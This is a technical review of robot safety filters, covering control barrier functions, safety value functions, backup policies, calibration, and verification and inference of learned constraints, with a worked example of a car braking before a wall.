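# Learned safety constraints and barrier functions that fail outside their training data, and what this means for guardrail costs in general AI agents

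## How a safety filter works and which of its parts are learned

A safety filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes, and corrects or replaces any that would lead to a failure such as a collision or a spill. The controller can be almost anything, including a hand-written program, a neural network, or a person with a joystick. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) show that if the filter blocks only the actions it must block to prevent failure, the best controller used with it performs as well as the best safe controller that could be designed from scratch, which is why engineers like the arrangement.

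In the classical version, an engineer derives the filter's central function from the laws of motion. This works for preventing collisions, but nobody has a usable formula for coffee spilling from a cup, so researchers now train the function on demonstrations, labelled images or simulated experience. A learned function can classify a state as safe when it leads to failure, especially where it had no training data. The same problem could affect guardrail costs, which are terms in an AI agent's objective meant to penalize unsafe plans enough that the agent doesn't choose them, and which would also have to be learned. A filter with no learned parts is the easiest place to see what a learned part must do.

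### A car and a wall

A car drives straight at a wall. Its state, the quantities that suffice to predict what happens next, consists of its distance d to the wall in metres and its speed v towards the wall in metres per second. Its action u is an acceleration between −4 m/s² (full braking) and 2 m/s² (full throttle). The dynamics are the rule by which state and action determine what follows. Here, d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. The failure set is the set of states that count as a safety violation, which here are all states with d below zero, where the car has gone into the wall.

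Being outside the failure set is not enough. Under full braking a car at speed v needs v²/8 metres to stop, so the number to watch is

h = d − v²/8,

the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Put the car 20 m from the wall. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 m, h is 7.5, and all is well. At 16 m/s it needs 32 m and h is −12. There are still 20 m of clear road ahead and nothing has broken, but the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does, at nearly 10 m/s even with the brakes full on.

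The safe set consists of the states from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set forever. Here it is the set where h is zero or more. Hsu and colleagues distinguish it from the larger set of states that are not failures yet. Much of the difficulty of learning a constraint comes from states where failure has not happened but can no longer be avoided. The second car is in such a state, even though a photograph of it would show nothing wrong.

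A safety filter cannot check every step of an endless future, so control theorists use forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts inside it never leaves. If some controller can achieve this for a set that contains no failures, the filter only has to check at each step that the next state stays inside the set. It is often trivial to find some such set, but hard to find one large enough to be useful. For example, the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall form such a set, but a filter built on it would keep the car parked.

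### The barrier condition and the filtering program

A control barrier function (CBF) turns forward invariance into a rule that a computer can check at every instant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside the set where h ≥ 0 exactly when h does not fall at the set's edge. The modern condition reaches into the interior as well. The function h is a CBF if, in every state of the set, some allowed action achieves

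dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the set h may fall fast, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. It can decay towards zero but cannot cross it. The linear term is a convenience, since any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero would serve. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a recent paper on building controllers from parts, also adopts the linear form, though its results hold for the others too.

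For the car, dh/dt is −v − vu/4. Full braking makes this zero, so the condition holds wherever h ≥ 0, which makes h a true barrier.

At each control cycle, the filter corrects the proposed action by solving a small quadratic program. Among the allowed actions that satisfy the inequality, it chooses the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposed action. For the car at 20 m and 10 m/s, with α set to 1 per second, the inequality reduces to u ≤ −1. The filter therefore replaces full throttle with gentle braking at 1 m/s², but makes no change if the driver is already braking at 2 m/s². With α set to 2, the limit rises to +2 and the filter allows full throttle. Both settings keep the car from hitting the wall, but the filter begins to brake earlier when α is lower.

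In the state with h = −12, the program has no solution because the inequality requires h to rise and the brakes can at best hold it constant. Ames and colleagues require the condition to hold on a wider region around the safe set, so that a system that noise pushes slightly outside will drift back, but this car's brakes are too weak for that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things a working filter needs, along with feasible corrective actions and up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds.

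### The safety value function and the backup policy

The formula for the car's h came from school physics. For more complicated systems, Ames and colleagues choose an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking, follow it forward from each state, and define h as the smallest margin reached along the way. For the car, this method also gives d − v²/8.

The safety value function V replaces the fixed manoeuvre with the best one available. It gives how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on, and a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, define it by a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values one step later:

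V(state) = min { margin now, best V among the possible next states }.

The margin can be any function that is negative exactly in the failure set; for the car, d works. If the car starts at 20 m and 16 m/s, the margin is 20. With one-second steps, full braking brings the car to 6 m and 12 m/s at the next step, where V is 6 − 18 = −12. Any gentler action leads to a lower V. The equation takes the smaller of 20 and −12, so V is already −12 at the start, while the road is still clear.

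A filter can use V as a switch. It predicts the next state, allows the proposed action if V there is zero or more, and otherwise takes the action that leads to the highest V. At 20 m and 10 m/s, with ten checks a second, the filter allows full throttle because V is still about 6 after a tenth of a second. It keeps allowing full throttle until V is almost zero, then brakes hard. Hsu and colleagues warn that such a filter can chatter at the boundary, with overrides switching on and off. Where V is smooth, it is also a valid CBF, so an engineer can use it in the quadratic program to get a gentler correction.

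It takes a lot of computation. The standard method fills in a grid over the state space, so the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Hsu and colleagues put the method's practical limit at six continuous variables, but the learned state in Nakamura and colleagues' simplest experiment has 544.

A filter can avoid computing V by relying on a backup policy, the behaviour it switches to when it refuses an action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several such filters. The backup policy has to bring the system to a region where it can stay indefinitely, which for the car means braking to a standstill. One method, model predictive shielding, simulates one step of the controller's chosen action followed by the backup manoeuvre at each cycle. If the simulated path stays clear and ends at rest, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it starts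 the backup manoeuvre, which the previous cycle's check has already shown to work from the current state. A related method, gatekeeper, searches for the latest moment at which the switch would still succeed, so it never needs to interrupt the controller more often than model predictive shielding does.

These filters are simple, but they can reject safe states because they judge an action by whether the backup policy could keep the system safe afterward. Suppose the car's backup policy brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a filter that relies on it would reject the state with 20 m left, even though hard braking would stop the car with 7.5 m to spare.

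### What each learned part has to get right

Engineers can replace four parts of a safety filter with learned models: the failure label, the barrier or value function, the dynamics, and the state representation. The filter's safety guarantee depends on each part in a different way.

A learned failure label, or cost predicate, is a classifier or score for whether a state violates the constraint. It suits failures that are easier to recognise than to define. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm not to spill sweets from an open bag, so they labelled camera images by hand and trained a classifier whose output serves as the margin. The Bellman equation then works backwards from that margin to compute V. If the classifier gives a real failure a positive margin, V can stay positive all the way into that failure, even when the equation is solved exactly, because the guarantee covers only the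 failure set the classifier has learned.

The barrier or value function has to satisfy its inequality everywhere the filter relies on it, not just on average. Sorting states into safe and unsafe is not enough either. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues object to an earlier classifier-based method because its training did not ensure that at least one action would keep the system inside the learned set. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) work out how much error is tolerable in one setting. If the system receives a reward of 1 for each step without failure, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a safe state has a value of 100 and a state doomed to fail within ten steps has a value below 10. A threshold roughly halfway between them gives a valid barrier as long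 as the learned value is not off by more than about 45 in any state.

That allowance is generous, but it applies to the worst state, and ordinary training scores are a poor guide to that. Tan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. A plain network earned an average return of 493 and one with a bounded output earned 500, which would normally count as equally good. But the barrier conditions held in 48% of states for the plain network and 75% for the bounded one. Hsu and colleagues write that filters that rely on neural value functions without further checks "come with no guarantees".

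Errors in the dynamics model make the filter predict motion incorrectly. A robust guarantee still holds if the real motion differs from the model's prediction, as long as the difference stays within a bound the designer set beforehand. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 2 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² used in the model. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the filter computes h = 7.5, but the true value is 20 − 25 = −5 because stopping takes 25 m. Some newer filters replace the laws of motion with a learned world model, which predicts how an encoding of the camera images changes with each action. A bound on this model's error is much harder to justify.

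Most of the theory assumes an accurate estimate of every relevant state variable. If the filter instead receives a single still image of the wall, the car looks the same at 10 m/s as at 16 m/s. Any function of that image must return the same answer for both speeds, even though the car is safe at 10 m/s and can no longer avoid hitting the wall at 16 m/s. A latent state, the vector of numbers into which an encoder compresses observations, must preserve the information that distinguishes such cases.

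Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter learns all four parts. They acknowledge that even a perfectly optimised value function would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Hsu and colleagues describe a more cautious design that learns only the backup policy and checks it by simulation at every cycle. A badly trained policy makes that robot overly conservative rather than dangerous, as long as the simulation and its error bounds are correct.

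### False-safe errors, needless refusals and calibration

On the wet road, the filter makes a false-safe error, which means it classifies a state or action as safe when it leads to failure. With the comfortable brakes, it makes the opposite mistake, a needless refusal. Needless refusals waste time and make the robot useless if there are enough of them, but a single false-safe error can cause a failure that can't be undone.

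The general theorem in Hsu and colleagues' review requires that whenever the monitor approves an action, the backup policy can still keep the system safe afterwards. It places no requirement on refusals. The theorem therefore holds with any number of needless refusals but allows no false-safe errors, because safety in each cycle depends on the approval in the cycle before. Once a wrong approval has let h drop below zero, the car hits the wall even if the filter is right about everything that follows.

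A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are unsafe approvals and how many are needless refusals. Nakamura and colleagues compared two learned filters for a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle. One used the car's true position and heading, and the other used camera images and the heading. Their F1 scores, a standard measure of classification accuracy, were almost equal at 0.987 and 0.984. But the filter with the true state wrongly approved 1.1% of all states and needlessly refused 0.8%, while the filter with images wrongly approved 0.3% and needlessly refused 2.1%. Of the truly unsafe states, the first filter missed 5% and the second 1.4%, so the image filter wrongly approved far fewer unsafe states despite its slightly lower score. These are shares of states, and a robot may visit some states much more often than others. Designers can also deliberately shift the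 balance between the two kinds of error. In their experiments with robot arms, Nakamura and colleagues let an action through only if V exceeded 0.3 or 0.4, although a threshold of zero would be enough in theory.

Conformal calibration chooses such a threshold from data. It uses held-out examples, which played no part in training, to keep the error rate on new examples from the same source within a chosen limit. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to robot alarms. Suppose a learned model gives every action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above the threshold. For a 5% limit, the engineer takes 99 held-out actions known to be unsafe, sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest. The filter misses a new unsafe action only if its score is below the threshold, which would place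 it among the five lowest of the 100 scores. If the new score is equally likely to land at any rank, the chance of a miss is 5 in 100. This limit holds even if the model scores danger poorly, but the filter then refuses more safe actions. With N unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the method can enforce is 1/(N + 1), which is about 3.8% for the 25 unsafe drone flights in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025).

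The argument about ranks requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing their joint probability. This is a weaker requirement than full independence. Luo and colleagues point out that several moments from one drive may resemble each other and yet each be exchangeable with the calibration set. The guarantee is correspondingly limited. It applies to each new case separately and doesn't rule out clusters of misses, which should concern the owner of a fleet even if they may not concern a single driver. It also doesn't extend from dry roads to wet ones, however many dry-road cases the engineer collects for calibration.

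## Barrier functions learned from demonstrations, and how far their proofs reach

Suppose nobody has worked out the car's braking formula, and a learner has to find the barrier from recordings of careful driving. The recordings contain no speed above 4 m/s, and the learner fits a straight line to them:

h = d − 0.5v.

The fit is cautious at the recorded speeds. At 2 m/s it requires 1 m of clear road when the brakes need only half a metre, and at 4 m/s it requires exactly the 2 m that the brakes need. But stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the fitted distance grows only linearly. At 12 m/s and 10 m from the wall, the fit gives 10 − 6 = +4, while the true value is 10 − 18 = −8, and the car will hit the wall at 8 m/s even under full braking. Testing on held-out recordings would not expose this, because the fit never classifies an unsafe state as safe at the speeds they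 cover.

The fit also breaks the derivative condition inside its own data, so correct labels on every state are not enough to make it a valid barrier. Here dh/dt is −v − 0.5u, which equals 2 − v under full braking. At the boundary, where h is zero, h must not fall, so the condition fails there at every speed above 2 m/s. For example, a car moving at 3 m/s, 1.5 m from the wall, is correctly labeled "safe" because it needs only 1.125 m to stop. Yet h is zero and falls by 1 m per second even under full braking, so the filter's quadratic program has no solution. If the fallback is full braking, the car stops 37.5 cm from the wall. If the fallback is comfortable braking at 2 m/s², the car needs 2.25 m to stop and hits the wall.

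At high speed the derivative condition gives some warning, but too late. With α set to 1, a car moving at 12 m/s with 10 m left would have to brake at 16 m/s² to satisfy the condition. That is impossible, so the filter would at least register a fault. At 17 m the program does have a solution, which is to brake at 2 m/s², but the car already needs 18 m to stop with the brakes full on.

### Conditions imposed at the samples

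Robey and colleagues published a method in 2020 that deals with both faults, within limits. It needs an exact model of the dynamics, a failure set that an engineer has already defined, and recorded pairs of a state and the action an expert took there. Inferring the failure set from behaviour is a separate problem. The learner has to find which states outside the failure set allow the system to stay safe.

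The method first draws a ball of radius ε around every recorded state. Together the balls make up the covered region, which must not overlap the failure set. The method then fills a thin layer around that region with artificial points and labels them unsafe. A computer can place these points on a grid or at random, so no expert has to visit them. The points need not be dangerous, because the label only marks where the data end.

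The learner then looks for the function with the smallest norm, roughly the simplest one, that meets three conditions:

- At recorded states, h is at least a positive margin γ_safe.
- At the artificial points, h is at most −γ_unsafe.
- At recorded states, with the expert's own action, dh/dt + αh is at least a positive margin γ_dyn.

The condition on dh/dt would have excluded d − 0.5v if the recordings had included states like the one at 3 m/s and 1.5 m, where dh/dt + αh is −1 under full braking and lower otherwise. The artificial points would also have excluded it, because some lie just above 4 m/s, where d − 0.5v is positive whenever there is enough road ahead. The learned function must be negative at those points, so a filter built on it will not let the car go much faster than 4 m/s, even on an empty road. The method thus refuses some safe speeds needlessly in order to keep the car where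 the learner had data.

The method uses the expert's own action at each recorded state to show that a suitable action exists there. The learner then doesn't have to search over actions, but the result depends on what the expert chose to do. Robey and colleagues advise that the demonstrations should show how to move away from the unsafe set, which recordings of a driver who only cruises at a steady speed would not do.

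The first two conditions can also conflict. A recorded state near the edge may lie very close to an artificial point, and h would then have to fall from +γ_safe to −γ_unsafe over a tiny distance. The method therefore leaves a buffer by applying the positive condition only to recorded states far enough from the layer. A wider buffer permits a smoother function but shrinks the guaranteed safe set.

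### From the samples to the states between them

So far the conditions hold only at a finite number of points, and Robey and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to extend them. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two states a distance r apart differ by at most L × r. If h is 0.1 at a recorded state and L is 6, for example, h cannot reach zero within 0.1/6, or about 0.017, of that state. If every state in a region is within that distance of a recorded state where h is at least 0.1, then h is non-negative throughout the region, including at unrecorded states.

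The same reasoning applies to all three conditions. Write ε for the largest gap between a state in the covered region and its nearest recorded state, ε′ for the corresponding gap in the artificial layer, and q for dh/dt + αh with the expert's action held fixed. The proof then needs

ε ≤ γ_safe / L_h, ε′ < γ_unsafe / L_h, and ε ≤ γ_dyn / L_q,

where L_h and L_q are the local Lipschitz constants of h and q. The inequality for γ_safe only has to hold inside the buffer. A steeper function needs denser data or larger margins.

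When these inequalities hold, the learned safe set lies inside the covered region and h is a valid barrier there. A car that starts in the learned safe set and obeys the filter therefore never leaves the covered region, so its safety doesn't depend on the value of h at 12 m/s, which is outside that region.

It does matter if the car starts outside, for example because a human driver hands over control at 12 m/s, or if a slope or gust that the model omits pushes it out, and the theorem covers neither case. Robey and colleagues define the learned safe set only within the covered region and the layer around it, but a trained network returns a number for any input, and no condition prevents that number from being positive beyond the layer. A filter that only evaluates h therefore can't distinguish a state in the region the proof covers from one far outside it when h is positive at both. It would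 need a separate check of how close the current state is to the data, or a function trained to be low on unfamiliar states, as some later methods provide.

### The proof in two dimensions and the network in six

Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions of their theorem on a system with two state variables, where a state was unsafe if either variable exceeded 1. The recorded states filled a ring around the origin, between radii of about 0.13 and 0.47, and the artificial unsafe points lay on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. The gaps were 0.0167 for the recorded states and 0.0333 for the artificial points. The margins were 0.1 for safe states, 0.3 for unsafe points and 0.01 for the derivative condition. At a sample that only just meets its margin, the slope of h can therefore be up to 6 among the recorded states and just under 9 in the layer of artificial points, but the slope of q can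 be at most 0.6. The researchers computed the slopes at the samples and found that the conditions held.

The learned safe set was much smaller than the real one. It left out everything beyond a radius of 0.5, and also the middle of the ring, which was harmless but contained no data. According to the paper, such a hole is also safe if the system can't get from it to a failure without first passing through the learned safe set, and the artificial points there are then unnecessary.

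In that experiment h was a weighted sum of 200 cosine waves, for which a formula bounds the slope. Bounding the slope of a neural network is harder. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all networks. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound quickly, but usually a very loose one. The derivative condition also requires a bound on how fast the gradient of h changes, and the only general method Robey and colleagues knew of was to estimate it by sampling after training. Sampling can miss the place where the gradient changes fastest, so it may underestimate the constant that the proof needs.

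Their second experiment did use a neural network. Two simulated aircraft, each described by its position and heading, had to stay at least 0.5 units apart, so the joint state had six variables. In one version, an automatic controller with a hand-derived barrier supplied demonstrations from 400 random starts. In another, people steered both aircraft in a browser game. They trained the network with a loss that penalises violations of the three conditions but does not strictly enforce them, so some violations can remain after training. In the tests, the aircraft started facing each other on a circle of radius 1 and would have collided without a filter. Both learned barriers steered them apart from every starting position tested, and kept them farther apart than the hand-derived barrier did.

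The test flights are encouraging evidence, but Robey and colleagues report checking the theorem's conditions only for the two-variable system. Only that experiment has a complete proof, and it did not use a neural network.

The number of samples required largely explains this. Placing one sample in every cube of side 0.1 in an n-dimensional unit box takes 10ⁿ samples, which is 100 for two variables and a million for the six variables of the aircraft. Nakamura and colleagues' 544-number learned state would take an infeasible 10⁵⁴⁴ samples.

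Even 10ⁿ samples are too few if the maximum distance from a state to its nearest sample has to stay fixed, because a cube's corners get farther from its centre as dimensions are added. To keep every state within 0.05 of a sample, a grid in two dimensions needs 15 points along each side, or 225 in all. In six dimensions it needs 25 along each side, or about 244 million.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth but argue that experts use only a small part of the state space, so the region to cover is far smaller than the whole box. Covering this smaller region takes fewer samples, but the theorem then offers no guarantee outside it, and the robot has to start inside it and stay there.

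### An uncertain model and a camera

The original theorem assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and that the filter receives the true state. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) relaxes both assumptions. It uses an imperfect model of the dynamics, an imperfect estimate of the state from sensor readings, and a bound on the error of each. The barrier condition must then hold after subtracting one amount for the model error and another for the measurement error.

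To apply the first subtraction to the car, suppose its real acceleration can differ from the commanded one by 0.4 m/s², so that full braking may deliver only 3.6 m/s² instead of 4. The original barrier, h = d − v²/8, then fails the stricter condition at its boundary, but one calculated for the weaker brakes, h = d − v²/7.2, satisfies it. At 10 m/s, this uncertainty about the brakes increases the clear road required from 12.5 m to 13.9 m.

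With sensor measurements, the barrier condition has to hold for every state that a reading could represent, given the error bound. The method guarantees this by multiplying the bound by the steepness of the terms in the condition. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that each measurement corresponds to only one state. A single image violates that assumption because it doesn't show speed, so they suggest using a sequence of images when speed has to come from the camera.

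They tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal variable of its speed controller, its sideways distance from the intended path and its heading error. An automatic controller that knew the true state supplied the demonstrations on a left turn. Building an artificial layer around an irregular cloud of data in four dimensions is hard, so they used the cloud's own edge. They relabelled recorded states as unsafe if they were rarely among the 200 nearest neighbours of other recorded states. They set the threshold to relabel 40% of the recorded states, all of which had been safe during the demonstrations.

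The first learned filter received the true state. Lindemann and colleagues ran it from a range of starting positions and headings, on the training course and on a second course that had supplied no data. One run on the second course ended in a collision. They don't trace the cause, which could be an error in the fitted model of the car, states unlike the training data, or a barrier condition that training had left unmet. One collision is little evidence of how often such a filter fails, but it shows that the complete procedure, with its robustness margins, did not prevent every crash on a new course.

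In the second version, a neural network estimated the sideways distance from dashboard camera images, while the filter still received the other three variables exactly. Relative to the expert, the car followed the path less closely than before, which Lindemann and colleagues attribute to the expert still using the true state.

Their theorem would make this a guarantee if the error bounds were correct. In the experiment, the researchers set the bound on the camera error to 0.1 and the combined steepness constants to 1, and they show the image network's accuracy on its training images. A bound that holds for those images may not hold on a different road. Their algorithm checks the theorem's conditions and repeats the training if the result is unsatisfactory, but they leave the definition of "satisfactory" to the application and concede that "satisfaction of all constraints may in practice not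 be possible".

### Exact checks on a trained network

Another approach is to train the barrier by any convenient method and then check it against the equations of motion. This check doesn't depend on which states the demonstrations covered. Anyone who knows how the car brakes can see that d − 0.5v fails at 12 m/s without any recordings from that speed.

The most precise checks rely on the structure of ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, so the state space divides into regions, and the gradient of h is a constant vector w within each one. If f(x) is the system's velocity at state x, h changes at the rate w · f(x). The safe set is forward invariant only if this rate is never negative on the boundary where h = 0.

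Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that it is enough to check this in each region that the boundary genuinely crosses, including the region's edges. Their algorithm takes one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds the boundary. Starting from the region there, it moves through shared faces into neighbouring regions until it has listed every region that contains part of the boundary. A numerical optimiser then searches each listed region for a point where h falls. One such point proves the barrier invalid. If the optimiser finds none, a logic solver tries to prove that none exists.

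Verification takes more computation as the number of regions grows. The method in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also has to check combinations of regions that meet, and n regions sharing a corner can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces this work by adding a term to the training loss that favours networks with fewer regions along the boundary.

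Ren and colleagues applied their checker to 24 trained networks on four systems:

| System | State variables | Networks checked | Proved invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 |

It proved seven of the 24 barriers invalid and the other 17 valid. The 2023 method, which can confirm a barrier but cannot refute one, confirmed five in the two-variable system and either gave no answer or ran out of memory on the rest. Six of the seven invalid barriers were among the 13 networks with two hidden layers, and the other was among the 11 with one hidden layer.

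The result shows that training can produce barriers that look finished but are wrong, and that a checker can find the errors when the system is small enough. These networks were test cases for a checker, so 7 in 24 is not an estimate of how often trained barriers fail in general. An invalid barrier also doesn't always lead to a crash. For example, d − 0.5v is invalid at 3 m/s and 1.5 m, but the car can still stop.

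All the networks were tiny by current standards. The largest had 192 hidden units and was used for a system with three variables. For a system with six variables, enlarging the network from two layers of 8 units to two layers of 12 made the check take about ninety times as long.

### Retraining on the failures

When a check fails, it often returns a state where the condition does not hold. A learner can add that state to its training data and train again, a procedure called counterexample-guided retraining.

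For the car, a check of d − 0.5v at speeds up to 4 m/s might return the state at 3 m/s and 1.5 m. One ReLU unit is enough for a repair:

h = d − 0.5v − 0.5 max(0, v − 2).

Under full braking, dh/dt is still 2 − v below 2 m/s, which is not negative there. Above 2 m/s it is now 4 − v, which is not negative up to 4 m/s. The repaired function is therefore a valid barrier for the recorded speeds. It is also more cautious, since at 4 m/s it requires 3 m of clear road when the brakes need 2 m.

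The repair holds only for the states the check covered. At 12 m/s and 15 m, the new function gives +4, but the true value is −3. If the engineer extends the check to 12 m/s, it will fail again and return new states to train on. This works because the engineer knows the equations of motion at that speed. A learner with only the recordings could not generate the new counterexamples.

Retraining may also go on indefinitely, since correcting one error can introduce another elsewhere. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, mention an earlier method that is guaranteed to finish in a finite number of rounds. But it restricts the barrier to a convex form and must solve a global optimisation problem in every round.

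### Certificates from computed samples

Mulagaleti and Del Prete return to the density argument, but apply it after training. They test the barrier condition at many points and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. A computer generates the points and calculates the next state from the equations of motion, so the number of samples no longer depends on how much driving an expert demonstrates.

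They also reduce the number of samples by spacing them unevenly. A small drop in h takes the system out of the safe set when it is close to the boundary, but further inside, h can drop much more in one step without reaching zero, so the samples there can be farther apart. With the constants from their example, their formula allows a gap of about 0.003 near the boundary and about 0.03 where h is 0.5 higher.

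The example has two state variables and a network with two layers of 10 units. Checking the whole safe set at the finest spacing took between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on how fast the researchers allowed h to fall. Dividing the set into 11 to 32 levels, each with its own spacing, reduced this to between 110,000 and 270,000. The smallest check still used more than five times as many samples as the 20,000 used to train the network.

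The proof needs upper bounds on two Lipschitz constants, one for the barrier and one for the combined motion of the system and its controller. For the motion, Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest comparing many pairs of sampled states and taking the steepest change, but this gives only a lower bound. If the true constant is larger than this estimate, the samples are too far apart and the certificate may be wrong.

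They also derive a version for random samples, which holds with a chosen level of confidence. By their bound, if a million random samples contain no violation, violating states fill at most about 0.0012% of the volume, with 99% confidence. In two dimensions that is nearly negligible, because a disc of that size in a unit square has a radius of 0.002. In a six-dimensional unit box, however, a ball with the same share of the volume has a radius of 0.12, so it spans almost a quarter of the box in every direction, and a robot could easily run into it. The number of samples needed to rule out a ball of a given size grows exponentially with the dimension, as it did for demonstrations.

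All of these checks depend on information that may not be available for a learned filter. Ren and colleagues need a formula for how the system moves under its controller, formulas for the starting states and the unsafe states, and a boundary that forms one connected piece. Mulagaleti and Del Prete need to calculate the next state from any state in a bounded region, and they also need a defined unsafe set. If the formula assumes dry brakes and the road is wet, the proof can be correct and still not apply to the actual car. For a filter that works on camera images, an engineer has neither an equation for how the images will change nor a formula for the unsafe ones.

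## Constraints and cost predicates inferred from behaviour and labels

The proofs and checks for barrier functions all require an engineer to specify the failure set first. This is easy when the failure is hitting a wall, but much harder when it is an off-road vehicle rolling over or a surgical robot damaging soft tissue. In such cases the learner has to infer the failure set from the behaviour of an expert who avoids it or from labels that people attach to failures.

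### Paths the expert did not take

If an expert repeatedly passes up an option that would have served the goal just as well, something probably rules that option out. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that the learner already knows what the expert wants, such as a short route to a goal, and that the expert chooses cheap routes exponentially more often than expensive ones. A route with cost c then has the probability

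P(route) = e^(−c) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−c) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route removes its term from Z, which makes every remaining route more probable. The most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the expert did.

Suppose four equally good paths lead to the goal, and ten recorded trips use only two of them. If all four paths are open, each recorded trip has a probability of 1/4. If the two unused paths are forbidden, that probability rises to 1/2, so the likelihood of all ten trips is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times higher. This is strong evidence for a constraint, because with all four paths open, ten trips would keep to those two only about once in a thousand times.

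A fifth path that costs 10 units more would contribute only e^(−10), or about 0.000045, times as much to Z as a cheap path does. Forbidding it would raise the likelihood of the ten trips by about 0.01%. The fifth path may lead over a cliff, but the trips provide almost no evidence of that, because hardly anyone would have taken it even if it were allowed. It would take about 61,000 trips, none of them along the fifth path, before forbidding it doubled the likelihood. If travellers cared half as much about cost, forbidding the path would raise the likelihood of ten trips by 1.7%, which is still very weak evidence.

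Choosing constraints by likelihood alone would favour forbidding everything the expert never did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most probability. They stop when the next addition barely reduces the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). In their main experiments, this means a reduction of 0.1 or less. In the path example, forbidding the first unused path reduces the divergence by 0.29, the second by 0.41 and the high-cost fifth path by 0.00002. These figures don't depend on the number of trips, so the algorithm would leave the fifth path open even after 61,000 trips.

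Scobee and Sastry found the same effect in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where an agent travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, their algorithm identified several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so it would probably be absent from the demonstrations even if it were allowed. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but left some of its squares unmarked and wrongly marked three squares of free floor as forbidden. A lower stopping threshold would have marked more of the obstacle at the risk of more false alarms.

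The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one volunteer had cut across a corner of the obstacle, the algorithm could not have forbidden the squares that person stepped on.

### When several explanations fit

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) search for trajectories with a lower cost than the expert's. If the expert was optimal, each of these trajectories must break the constraint somewhere, though its cost doesn't show where. Their method then looks for unsafe sets that are consistent with all the safe and unsafe trajectories, and it learns a set of states that are guaranteed to be unsafe. This prevents needless refusals, but a safety filter would benefit more from a guarantee that the unmarked states are safe. Those states may be unsafe too, so a filter that approves them can make false-safe errors.

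Later work, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, extends the approach to constraints represented by neural networks. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. The usual procedure alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to make the expert's behaviour more likely, until the policy matches the expert.

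*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. In the path example, a penalty of 10 units on each of the two unused paths would make the ten trips only 0.05% less likely than a ban would. But in a new task where the robot gains 50 units by arriving early, it would accept the penalty, whereas a ban would still stop it.

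Researchers generally resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known and choosing the smallest constraint set that explains the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one version, in which the learner maximises the likelihood minus a penalty on the size of the set. Small sets prevent overfitting, but they permit any hazard that the demonstrations contain no evidence about. By contrast, Robey and colleagues' barrier method labels the edge of the data unsafe. Assuming a known reward is also demanding. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that people's preferences usually reflect an unknown mixture of objectives, while constraint inference needs the task and safety objectives separated in advance.

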